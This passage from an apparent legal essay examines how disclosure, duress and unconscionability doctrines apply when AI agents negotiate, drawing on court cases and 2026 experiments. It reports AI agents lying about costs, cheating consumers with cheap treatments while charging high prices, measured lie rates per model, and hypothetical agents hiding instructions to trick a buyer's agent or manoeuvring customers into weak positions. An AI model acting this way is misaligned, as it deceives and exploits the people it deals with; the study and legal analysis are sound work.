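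Kronman argued that people would stop paying to discover information if the law made them share it. An oil company would have little reason to hire geologists if it had to tell each farmer their findings before buying the land. Kronman conceded that Organ seemed to have learned of the peace by luck. But he thought courts should set rules for whole classes of information, and traders usually learn about market conditions by looking for them.

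AI agents make the distinction harder to draw. Suppose a used-car dealer's agent reads ten thousand repair records overnight, for a few pence, and predicts that a particular car's gearbox will fail within a year. Kronman counts the cost of gaining expertise, such as going to business school, so the dealer could argue that the price of the agent counts too. That would be a fair argument if the dealer had bought the agent to make such predictions. If the dealer had bought it to answer customers' emails, and the prediction was a by-product, the dealer would be more like the man on the bus.

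The dealer might also say that the prediction is only an opinion. Krawiec and Zeiler illustrate the rule on opinions with an example from the nineteenth-century writer Gulian Verplanck. An insurance company director who thinks premiums across the industry are too low may sell his shares without saying so, but he must disclose that losses have used up half the company's capital. An agent's forecast about a gearbox resembles the director's view of the industry, even if the forecast is far more reliable. If courts keep this distinction, a dealer might have to disclose the repair records but not the agent's prediction, which the buyer could not have worked out herself.

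Kronman limited his argument to socially productive information. News of peace helps merchants decide how much tobacco to ship, but knowing the most that one buyer will pay mainly helps the seller take more of the surplus. Hirshleifer (1971), writing about technological information, pointed out that people have a private reason to acquire knowledge that gives them this kind of advantage, whether or not it is useful to society. Under Kronman's argument, the law has little reason to protect a seller's knowledge of a buyer's limit. The seller's best reply is that such knowledge sometimes saves a deal, because an agent that learns a buyer cannot go above $35,500 may lower its price instead of losing her.

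Courts don't seem to follow Kronman closely. Krawiec and Zeiler analysed 466 decisions from more than two centuries of American disputes about silence. Courts were more likely to require disclosure of hidden defects, and between parties in a relationship of trust. Casual acquisition of the information did not by itself make courts more likely to require disclosure, nor did the other side's lack of equal access to it, but the two together made them significantly more likely to do so. The dealer's overnight prediction could easily meet both conditions. But the trend is unfavourable to the buyer, because courts had become less willing over time to impose duties of disclosure, contrary to what most commentators believed.

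Scheppele's *Legal Secrets* offers a rival account based on fairness, in which disclosure depends on whether both sides had equal access to the information. Access is equal if both sides are capable of making the same effort to find the information and would be equally likely to succeed. On this view, a capability gap can itself create a duty to speak. Krawiec and Zeiler deliberately left differences in education and knowledge out of their measure of access, so their results do not test this part of her theory. Krawiec has objected that no two people are ever truly equal and that nobody has said where to draw the line. Wherever it is drawn, a human dealing with a very capable agent would lack equal access to nearly everything the agent infers.

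Insurance is a large exception to the general rule in contract law that neither side has to volunteer information. People buying insurance traditionally had to tell the insurer nearly everything relevant, because marine insurers often covered ships already at sea and could not inspect them. The duty fell on the side that could find out the facts, even though the insurer was usually the more sophisticated party. If an insurer's AI agent can now estimate a customer's risks better than she can, the same reasoning would have the insurer disclose more.

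### What doctors must say

Medical law puts the duty to disclose on the expert. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury had an operation on his spine, and his surgeon did not tell him that it carried a risk of paralysis of about one percent. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Many American courts at the time asked only whether a doctor had disclosed what other doctors customarily would. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected that test, reasoning that the decision belongs to the patient, so the profession cannot set the limits on what patients are told. The court held that a doctor must disclose a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think significant.

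The court allowed exceptions for emergencies when the patient cannot consent, and for cases where the information would seriously harm her. A doctor's fear that she might refuse the treatment does not justify withholding information. To win damages, a patient must also show that a prudent person in the same position would have refused if told. The court contrasted the doctor's duty to disclose with arm's-length dealings, because patients depend on their doctors for nearly everything they know about the decision.

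The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because serious harm to the baby was rare. When shoulder dystocia occurred, the risk of injury to the nerves of the arm was about 0.2 percent, and the risk of a trapped umbilical cord, which can cause brain damage or death, was below 0.1 percent. The obstetrician also believed that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities after his shoulders became stuck.

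The court held that the obstetrician should have told Montgomery about the risk, and that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material. Montgomery had expressed worries about the birth but had not asked about this particular risk. The judges thought it unrealistic to rely on patients to ask, since they may not know there is anything to ask about. They also warned doctors against "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she could not be expected to grasp, and against routinely demanding a signature. A later section covers whether warnings work.

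Under *Montgomery*, a risk is also material if the doctor should know that the particular patient would care about it. A violinist, for example, may mind a small risk to one finger more than most people would. If this test applied to a capable AI agent, it could be demanding, because the agent might learn from an hour's conversation which facts matter to a customer, and it would have to tell her more as it learned more about her. Under ordinary contract law, it could use the same knowledge to decide what to leave out.

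Doctors must also discuss reasonable alternative treatments. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need not discuss an option she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. Neil McCulloch had died of a heart condition, and his family argued that his cardiologist should have discussed anti-inflammatory drugs. She had not thought them appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him, and the court found for the health board. In the court's example, a doctor who properly considers only four of ten possible treatments reasonable must discuss those four and their material risks, but not the other six.

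AI agents need some filter of this kind because they can produce options faster than anyone can read them. But *McCulloch* leaves the filtering to the better-informed side. That is tolerable in medicine because a court can ask other doctors what they would have offered, but car dealers have no comparable body of opinion about which cheaper cars a salesperson should mention.

In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests unrelated to the patient's health, including financial ones, that may affect their medical judgement. John Moore had his spleen removed at a Los Angeles hospital as treatment for leukaemia. According to his complaint, his doctor had already planned to use the tissue for research, had him travel from Seattle for years to give further samples, and profited from a patented cell line grown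 from his cells. Moore didn't need to understand cell biology to see why the doctor's interest mattered, so this kind of disclosure could remain useful even when an AI agent knows far more than the person it is dealing with.

### An inferred price under both rules

In the earlier car example, the buyer could get the same car across town for $37,000, and the dealer would sell for as little as $35,000. Suppose the dealer's agent infers her limit from a remark about the other dealer and from how quickly she replies, and then holds firm at $36,900. The buyer knows her own limit, but she doesn't know that the agent has worked it out and set the price accordingly.

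| What the dealer's agent knows | Ordinary contract rule | Medical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Her limit is about $37,000, and the price reflects it | May stay silent | Must tell her |
| The dealer would accept $35,000 | May stay silent | Must tell her, if a lower price counts as a reasonable alternative |
| The dealer gains when she pays more | May stay silent | Must tell her |
| The gearbox has a hidden fault | Must often tell her | Must tell her |
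| She wrongly thinks that the written contract includes a warranty | Must tell her | Must tell her |

Contract law has long let people hide how badly they want a deal. Krawiec and Zeiler give the example of a horse seller who is about to leave town and would take any price, but doesn't have to say so. The dealer's agent may therefore refuse to answer if she asks for its lowest price. But it must not claim that the dealer paid $36,500 for the car if the real figure was $34,000. A claim that $36,900 is "the best we can do" is harder to classify, because courts have been reluctant to treat statements of opinion or intention as statements of fact.

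How the agent learned her limit could also matter. A land buyer who discovers oil by trespassing may have to disclose it, even though one who discovers it lawfully need not. Asking her personal agent for her budget seems lawful, but breaking into her account to read it resembles trespass. Using a hidden instruction to trick her personal agent into revealing it seems closer to trespass than to asking.

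The full medical rule would go too far here. If the dealer had to reveal that it would accept $35,000 while the buyer could hide her own limit, she could offer $35,000 and expect to take the whole surplus. Medical law can require so much disclosure because the doctor is supposed to be on the patient's side. The rule in *Moore* is easier to apply here. It would require the agent to disclose that it acts for the dealer, that the dealer profits when the buyer pays more, and that it based the price on an estimate of what she would pay. The dealer could still keep its minimum price secret, but it could no longer benefit from the buyer not knowing how the price was set.

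### Experiments with hidden information

Two experiments from 2026 show what AI agents do with such advantages. Both tested agents against other agents, so they don't measure how a person would fare.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models while varying what each side knew. In the bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged two, four or six messages about the price of one item. Depending on the condition, they knew only their own figure, knew also that a profitable deal was possible, or knew both exact figures. The researchers scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split of the surplus. On this scale, the $36,900 car sale would score 0.19.

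Knowing the exact figures sometimes led agents to make more deals, but much less equal ones. With four messages, pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached agreement 93.3 percent of the time when they knew both figures, up from 70 percent when they knew only that a deal was possible. The average score of the deals they reached fell from 0.84 to 0.24. This supports both the seller's reply to Hirshleifer and the worry behind his point, because the knowledge led to more deals but also helped one side take most of the gain. More time to bargain helped many of the models. With six messages, seven of the ten scored better overall with exact figures.

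In the case closest to the car dealer's, only the seller knew both figures. When the seller made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, all ten models gained more as sellers than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, nine of the ten did no better as sellers with the extra knowledge. The buyers also knew less here than in the comparison, which may explain part of the first result. Still, the results suggest that knowing a buyer's limit helps a seller most when the seller also names the price, as shops usually do.

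A rule that forced both sides to reveal their limits could leave both worse off, at least among agents like those in one simulated auction. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others'. Revealing all values and costs to everyone lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, they fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, which made many worthwhile trades fail.

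Erdogan and colleagues also published a conversation in which a seller misstated its cost. The seller, running Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, running GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer then estimated in its own private reasoning that the seller's cost was somewhat above 25. The seller later turned down 26, again calling it below cost, and both got nothing. This is one example, and they do not claim that it shows an intent to deceive; a later section reports how often negotiating models lie. But it does show a gap in the law of misrepresentation, because the right to cancel a contract does not help a buyer when a false statement has prevented the contract.

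*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies markets in which the seller also diagnoses what the buyer needs, as mechanics and doctors do. Four experts competed for four consumers, all running GPT-5.1. Each consumer had an equal chance of a small or a big problem, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed either kind. A solved problem was worth 10 to the consumer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

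Erlei and Meub ran 600 markets that lasted one round and others that lasted 16 rounds. In one set of markets, experts could give either treatment and charge either price. In another, consumers could verify which treatment they had received, so the expert had to charge the matching price. In the third, experts were liable, so they had to solve the consumer's problem.

Without any rule, single-round experts with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and consumers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers came back, but the cheating continued. When consumers could not recognise experts from round to round, experts with no stated objective gave the cheap treatment for 99.8 percent of big problems, compared with 73 percent in an earlier experiment with human participants. Telling the experts to care only about fairness between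 themselves and the consumer reduced this to 1.7 percent. The consumers had mostly looked for low prices and paid little attention to what the experts stood to gain by cheating.

Letting consumers verify the treatment, a form of disclosure, did little to stop this. In the human experiment, verification raised the market's share of the available gains from 13 to 34 percent. Among agents with no stated objective, it lowered that share from 47 to 9 percent, and the experts still gave the cheap treatment for every big problem. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may reason better about a seller's incentives.

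Liability worked much better, though Erlei and Meub tested it only in single-round markets. Every consumer took part and had their problem solved, although some experts still overcharged. Consumers no longer had to work out what the expert knew, because the expert had to fix the problem either way. The simulation enforced this rule perfectly, but Erlei and Meub note that real customers often cannot prove fraud or negligence.

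## Bargaining power: duress and unconscionable terms

Disclosure does little for a buyer who needs a car by Monday and has nowhere else to get one. Two doctrines in contract law deal with such bargains. Duress lets a person cancel an agreement that the other side obtained by an improper threat that left her no reasonable alternative. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a very one-sided deal that someone made without real choice.

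### When a threat amounts to duress

Under section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a contract is voidable if the other party's improper threat induced the victim to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) gives the example of a supplier who threatens to hold up a shipment unless the buyer pays more than the contract price. This is not duress if the buyer could get identical supplies from someone else. Whether the threat induced the agreement depends on how it affected the actual victim, so the rule protects unusually timid people too. This protection could matter if AI agents learn which customers give in easily.

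The threat need not be the victim's main reason for agreeing. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), the managing director of an Australian company signed a deed to buy out a rival after a long boardroom fight. The rival had threatened to have him murdered, but the trial judge found that the director signed mainly because he thought the deal commercially necessary. The Privy Council still set the deed aside. Lord Cross compared duress with fraud, where courts refuse to weigh a lie against the victim's other reasons for agreeing.

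Victims of economic pressure have to prove more. They must show at least that they would not have agreed without the threat, according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press. Suppose an AI agent negotiating with a small supplier sends it forty messages. Thirty-nine contain ordinary arguments, and one threatens to break an existing contract. The supplier would have to prove that it would have refused without that one message.

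Economic pressure must also be illegitimate to count as duress. Threats to do something unlawful, such as breaking a contract, usually are illegitimate, but lawful pressure rarely is. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a small agency in Birmingham, sold almost only the airline's tickets, and the airline then had the only direct flights between the UK and Pakistan. Other agents were in dispute with the airline over unpaid commission. In September 2012 the airline gave Times Travel notice that it would end their contract, and three days later it cut the agency's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. Both steps were lawful. The airline then offered a new contract on condition that the agency gave up its claims to past commission, the largest of which was worth about £1.2 million.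 A director asked to take the draft away and get legal advice, but the airline refused, and the agency signed.

The trial judge found that the airline owed that £1.2 million but had genuinely believed it didn't. All five Supreme Court justices held that this was not duress. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, found only two situations in which English courts had treated lawful pressure as duress. In one, someone uses their knowledge of a crime by the victim, or by the victim's close relative, to extract a benefit. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses illegitimate means to put the claimant in a weak position, then makes them drop the claim. A shipowner did this after promising a vessel to a customer and then hiring it out to someone else. It assured the customer that it would find a substitute and pay for any losses. Once the customer had run out of time to look elsewhere, the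 owner would supply the substitute only if the customer gave up its claims for those losses.

Lord Burrows would have gone further and found duress where a party demands that the other drop a claim, does not believe it has a defence to the claim, and deliberately makes the other more vulnerable to the demand. Lord Hodge thought this too uncertain for commerce. He also pointed out, about a similar rule, that victims would struggle to prove what the other side had believed.

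### Threats, offers and what they are compared with

In *Barton v Armstrong*, two dissenting judges observed that people in business often act under overwhelming pressure, and that having no choice in this sense does not undo consent. Courts therefore have to decide which kinds of pressure are unacceptable. The philosopher Robert Nozick explained in 1969 why this is hard. A threat makes someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept, but both depend on a baseline, the situation with which we compare the proposal.

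Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with a usual morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested that when what normally happens differs from what morally should happen, we should use whichever the recipient would prefer as the baseline, so the owner is making a threat.

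The airline's proposal has the same ambiguity. It was a threat compared with the agency's position that August, when it had 300 tickets a fortnight, but an offer of a new contract compared with what the airline would have owed the agency once the old contract ended, which was no tickets. The Supreme Court's approach comes close to using legal entitlements as the baseline. That is predictable, but it means that a party with few entitlements can rarely complain of duress.

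*Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) discusses two examples from the philosopher Tom Dougherty that support a baseline of this kind. A man called Uncool wants to get into a struggling nightclub's VIP area. In one version, he says he will stop coming to the club if he isn't let in, which will cost it $1,000. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours, which will also cost it $1,000. The owner faces the same loss and pressure in both, but only the threat of slander seems to invalidate the owner's consent. Uncool is free to stay away but not to spread lies about the club. The pressure a victim feels therefore cannot be the only test of whether consent is valid.

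Kostritsky, in *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases*, groups theories of this sort under the heading of a "moral baseline". Seidenfeld and Mungan, in *Duress as Rent-Seeking*, think courts still lack a coherent account of when a threat is wrongful if it involves neither a crime nor a tort. They propose that such a threat is wrongful when its motive is rent-seeking, or trying to capture wealth without creating any. This test would explain many cases, but it depends on motive, which is hard to establish when an AI agent made the threat.

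Individual pricing also makes it harder to find a baseline in the normal course of events. A customer whose insurer has charged everyone £40 a month for years can see that £60 is worse than usual. If an agent quotes each customer a different price every month, there may be no usual price to compare a quote with.

### Absent choice and one-sided terms

Unconscionability does not require a threat. The classic American case, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), concerned a shop in Washington, DC that sold furniture on credit. Its contracts spread each payment across everything the customer had bought there, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. Ora Lee Williams had paid about $1,400 towards $1,800 of goods over five years. She fell behind after buying a $515 stereo, and the shop tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957. When it sold her the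 stereo, the shop knew she was raising seven children on $218 a month.

The appeals court described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the contracts met this test. A lack of choice can come from poverty or from not understanding the terms, and both may have affected Williams.

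Under Australia's leading case, *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), the stronger side must also have had reason to suspect the weaker side's disadvantage. An elderly couple with limited English mortgaged their property to guarantee the debts of their son's building company. They thought their liability stopped at $50,000, but it had no limit. The bank knew that the company was in trouble and had helped it look solvent. The High Court set the transaction aside because the couple were at a special disadvantage and the bank's manager knew enough that a reasonable person would have suspected it.

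English courts have rejected a broader principle based on inequality of bargaining power. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), an old farmer had pledged his farm, his only real asset, to support his son's failing business. The law firm Hausfeld's *Supreme Court curtails the scope of economic duress* recounts that Lord Denning proposed inequality of bargaining power as the "common thread" connecting duress, undue influence and unconscionable bargains. The other two judges also found for the farmer, but only because he had trusted the bank to advise him. In *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985), the House of Lords declined to adopt Lord Denning's principle, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed in the airline case that English law has no such doctrine. The Supreme Court considered regulating unequal bargaining power a job for Parliament. Legislation on unfair terms, which a later section covers,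 partly regulates it.

English courts still set aside some unconscionable bargains, but only if the claimant was at a serious disadvantage, the other side exploited this in a morally culpable way, and the resulting bargain was oppressive, not merely hard or foolish.

### Uber's arbitration clause

Canada has moved furthest from this position. In 2017 David Heller, who delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app, started a class action arguing that Uber had broken Ontario's employment laws. Uber replied that he had agreed to take any dispute to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process would have cost him US$14,500 in fees, not counting travel or lawyers. He earned $20,800 to $31,200 a year working 40 to 50 hours a week, and said that a typical driver's claim was for less than $100.

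In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the clause was unconscionable. They held that unconscionability requires an inequality of bargaining power that results in an improvident bargain. Bargaining power is unequal when one party cannot adequately protect its own interests in making the contract. A bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker.

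They gave two common examples of inequality, each with its own test for the bargain. In cases of necessity, such as a rescue at sea, the weaker party would accept almost any terms because nearly any deal would leave them better off. Courts should therefore ask whether the rescuer has gained too much, for instance by charging far above the market price. In cases of "cognitive asymmetry", only one party can understand what the terms mean, so courts should ask whether the terms the weaker party failed to understand defeat that party's reasonable expectations.

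Heller's case was largely of the second sort. He could accept Uber's contract or reject it, but not negotiate. The contract didn't mention the fee, only the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which Uber had not attached. Even a driver who read every word would have had no reason to suspect that asserting his rights would cost most of a year's income.

The majority rejected Uber's much stricter test, under which the weaker party would also have to lack suitable advice and the stronger party would have to take advantage knowingly. Deliberate exploitation can be strong evidence of inequality, but a weaker party is just as badly off when the exploitation is inadvertent. Requiring knowledge would also protect companies whose standard contracts bind people they never deal with personally.

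Justice Brown agreed that Heller should win, but only because the clause denied him access to justice. He objected that almost every contract involves some inequality of bargaining power, and that most scholars require that the stronger side at least had reason to know of the other's weakness. Without that requirement, he argued, businesses could not tell which of their contracts courts would enforce. He also thought the majority should have weighed the clause against everything Heller got from the deal, including his income. Justice Côté dissented and would have sent the dispute to arbitration if Uber advanced the fees. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), calls the result predictable given how much arbitration would have cost Heller upfront.

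### Proving what an AI agent knew or intended

Some kinds of duress would be fairly easy to prove against an AI agent. Under section 176 of the Restatement, a threat to commit a crime or to have someone prosecuted is improper whatever the speaker believes, so the agent's message would itself be the evidence. But a threat to sue is improper only if the party makes it in bad faith. A debt collector's agent could threaten ten thousand people with lawsuits without anyone at the firm having formed a belief about whether a particular person owed the money.

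The English rule on lawful pressure has the same weakness. An agent trained to maximise profit might learn to do what the shipowner did: reassure a customer, let time run out and then make its demand. The customer could show what the agent had said and when. But the decision in the shipowner's case rested partly on a finding that it had manoeuvred its customer in order to drive a hard bargain. If an agent had learned the tactic on its own, the firm using it could say that nobody there had planned it.

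In *Amadio*, the couple could point to a bank manager who had met them. After *Quoine v B2C2*, a customer who deals only with an agent would again struggle to show that the firm itself knew of her disadvantage. She might do better to argue that the firm had reason to know, because it could have searched its own transcripts for signs of confusion. The English requirement of moral culpability is even harder to meet, unless the firm's staff saw what was happening and let it continue.

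The Canadian test avoids these problems because a court can look at the customer's position, the terms and the market price without asking what anyone knew. This makes it the most useful test against a far more capable agent, but it also strengthens Justice Brown's objection. If one side is always a highly capable AI agent, a court could find cognitive asymmetry in almost any complicated contract. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether the terms were improvident, and the doctrine would become a general power to review terms for fairness. Judges could limit this power by requiring that the customer could not reasonably have understood the disputed term, as Heller could not have known about the fee.

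Individual contracts would also make the test harder to use. *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* (Lombardi, 2026) describes the risk that firms could use AI to write tailored terms that escape both regulators and courts. Every Uber driver in Ontario had much the same clause, so one ruling could help them all. If an agent had written a different clause for each driver, each driver might have needed a separate ruling, and few would have sued over $100.

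### Power and skill

The doctrines of duress and unconscionability mostly protect people who have no good alternative or who cannot understand the terms. They do little for someone who understands a deal, could walk away from it, and bargains badly. Kiener and Patterson note that a business owner cannot complain if a rival puts them out of business through greater skill. Courts treat negotiation in much the same way.

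The earlier car example shows the difference. A skilled agent that held firm at $36,900 took 95 percent of the $2,000 surplus. Now suppose the other car is gone and the buyer needs a car by Monday to start a job, so she would pay up to $45,000. The dealer would still accept $35,000, so the surplus is now $10,000. An agent that again took 95 percent would charge $44,500.

| | Other car available | Other car gone |
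|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer would pay | $37,000 | $45,000 |
| Surplus | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Price if the agent takes 95% | $36,900 | $44,500 |
| Buyer's gain from the deal | $100 | $500 |

The buyer gains slightly more from the deal at $44,500 than she did at $36,900, because her alternative to buying is now much worse. Comparing the deal with her alternatives would therefore not reveal the problem, which is why the Canadian judges look at the stronger side's gain when someone is desperate. A Canadian court might find the price improvident because it is about 20 percent above what the other dealer had been asking. An English court probably would not intervene, since the dealer did nothing to cause her difficulty and charging a high price is not in itself morally culpable.

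A court in either country would probably not help the buyer who paid $36,900, because she understood the price, had an alternative and paid slightly less than the other dealer was asking. There is a reasonable case for leaving such bargains alone. As long as she judges her alternative correctly, the seller's skill alone cannot make her worse off than walking away, and courts have no good way to decide how much of the surplus each side deserves. But the law developed when most people met a range of negotiators, some better than they were and some worse. If AI agents took 95 percent of the surplus in every purchase she made, she would lose nearly all the benefit of shopping around without ever having a legal claim.

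An agent's skill can also create bargaining power. The dealer's agent might tell her that it is holding the car for her at $35,800, wait until the other car has sold, and then ask for $44,500. She would have a better legal argument than if the other car had simply sold, because the agent's assurance caused her to lose her alternative. If the assurance bound the dealer to sell at $35,800, she could sue for breach of contract. But a capable agent may be good at hinting that it will hold the car without promising to, and then she might have no remedy.

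### Whether protection leaves weak parties with no deal

Refusing to enforce hard bargains can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Alan Wertheimer, whom Kiener and Patterson quote, points out that we hope never to have cancer but want to be able to authorise chemotherapy if we do. Someone close to starvation needs to be able to accept an unattractive job. If desperation alone made contracts voidable, fewer people would deal with the desperate. American courts have followed this reasoning in hard cases. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a court refused to undo the sale of a Picasso by a Jewish couple who had needed money to flee fascist Italy, because the buyers had not caused the couple's plight.

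The dissenting judge in *Williams* made a similar point about credit. People on public assistance may need it, and shops that sell to them on credit set their prices to cover the risk. Suppose a lender lends £1,000 each to people whom banks have turned away and asks each to repay £1,300. If one in five repays nothing, the lender collects an average of £1,040 per loan. If courts considered £1,300 excessive and enforced only £1,200, it would collect an average of £960, lose £40 per loan and stop lending.

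But a court can sometimes lower a high price without ending the trade. If the lender in the example had asked for £1,800, it would have collected £1,440 on average, and a court could have cut the repayment to £1,300 without driving it away. Courts have long done this with rescues at sea. In a 1903 case that the UK Supreme Court cites, a tug captain had demanded £1,000 to help a ship in danger. The court reduced this to £200, which still paid him for the rescue. To do this, a court has to know roughly what the stronger side's costs and risks are, and a mistake can end a useful trade. High prices in emergencies also attract sellers and rescuers, so a court that cuts them too far may leave nobody to help.

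This objection is weaker when a high price reflects only an AI agent's estimate of what the customer will pay. The dealer who charged $44,500 would have sold the car for $35,000, so a court could cut the price by up to $9,500 and he would still have been willing to sell.

That argument also has less force against terms that people never noticed. Wertheimer's patient understands the chemotherapy she wants the power to agree to, but Heller had no way of knowing about the fee, so being able to agree to it gave him no useful freedom. The court struck out only the arbitration clause and left the rest of his contract in place. Justice Brown could reply that Uber might recover the cost of lawsuits by paying drivers less, but drivers can see their pay and compare it with what other companies offer.

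The Canadian majority also argued, quoting the legal scholar Jean Braucher, that businesses that would rather treat customers decently lose out to rivals that don't, unless the law restrains everyone. AI agents could increase this pressure, because a firm that told its agent to leave customers a fair share would give up profits that its competitors' agents were taking.

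## How people fare when stronger AI agents negotiate

A firm gains more by letting its agent bargain hard when the agent is much better at bargaining than the firm's customers. The car example assumed that a skilled agent could take 95 percent of the surplus. Experiments with people have found much smaller gaps, although they used older models than those in use in December 2026.

### People against a model

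In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an elite American business school negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, each student sold a small property to the model, and only the price was negotiable. Each side knew only its own price limit, and they had up to six rounds of messages to agree. Any deal divided a fixed surplus of $200,000. In the 68 deals analysed, students kept an average of $79,449, or 39.7 percent, and GPT-5 took the other $120,551.

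Suppose, as an invented example, that the seller would accept anything above $500,000 and the buyer would pay up to $700,000. An even split would give a price of $600,000, and the students' average share would give $579,449. At that price, the seller would get about $20,600 less than with an even split, but would still be nearly $80,000 better off than without a deal. If the car buyer kept the same share of her $2,000 surplus, she would pay about $36,200 instead of the $36,900 in the earlier example.

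GPT-5's bargaining skill may not explain the whole gap. The students were always the sellers, and no students did the same exercise with each other, so selling may have been the harder role. But these students had just spent a semester learning to negotiate, so most customers, who have not, would probably do worse.

In a second exercise, students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with seven issues, including salary, start date and location. Here the two sides could increase the surplus by trading concessions. For example, a candidate who cares mostly about location can accept an early start date in return for the city she wants. The students took a lesson on this kind of trade just beforehand. They got 53.8 percent of the surplus on average, but with only 40 deals this was not significantly different from an even split. The lesson may have helped, but there was no comparison group of students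 who hadn't taken it.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that people and an older model, GPT-4o, did about equally well in a game about trading coloured chips. Groups of three people achieved 59 percent of the maximum possible gains, and groups of three GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent. But the study had no mixed groups, so these totals do not show whether people or agents would have gained more when playing each other. The agents tended to make generous offers, which a person might have exploited.

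People also bargain differently when they think they are facing an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divided 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave out the third. Some players were labelled as AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less. When a player labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposal gave the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The penalty was about the same when players were told that the AI was acting for a person.

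This experiment measured how people react to a label and did not test an AI agent's skill. But the results suggest that customers who know they are dealing with an AI may bargain harder and recover some of what its skill would cost them. Firms therefore have a reason to hide that their negotiator is an AI. The same reaction could also hurt people who send a personal agent to bargain for them.

### How often models lie

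Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with each other and counted the lies in each conversation. They counted only false statements of fact, such as a wrong figure for the model's own limit or an invented order from a boss. Vague remarks like "budget is tight" did not count.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 |
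| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 23 |
| Grok 4 | 11 |

These figures are approximate. GPT-5 produced the counts, which matched those of two human readers fairly well, but other models that judged the same conversations often disagreed. The rates also depended heavily on the kind of negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 50 lies per 100 messages when only a price was at stake and 23 when there were several issues. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 24 when only a price was at stake and 48 when there were several issues.

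Lying seemed to help only a little. In the negotiations over several issues, when a model told one more lie per message than its opponent, it got only about three percentage points more of the surplus. A customer who agreed to a deal because of a lie might be able to cancel it, but only if she discovered the lie.

### When one side has the weaker agent

People who have their own agent may still be at a disadvantage if the other side's agent is better. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal, which it ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

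Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12 and about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. The mean is probably the fairer comparison, because a few expensive items can raise an average difference. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented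 the seller and $65 when Opus did.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A person with a weak agent therefore may not be able to compensate by telling it to be tough.

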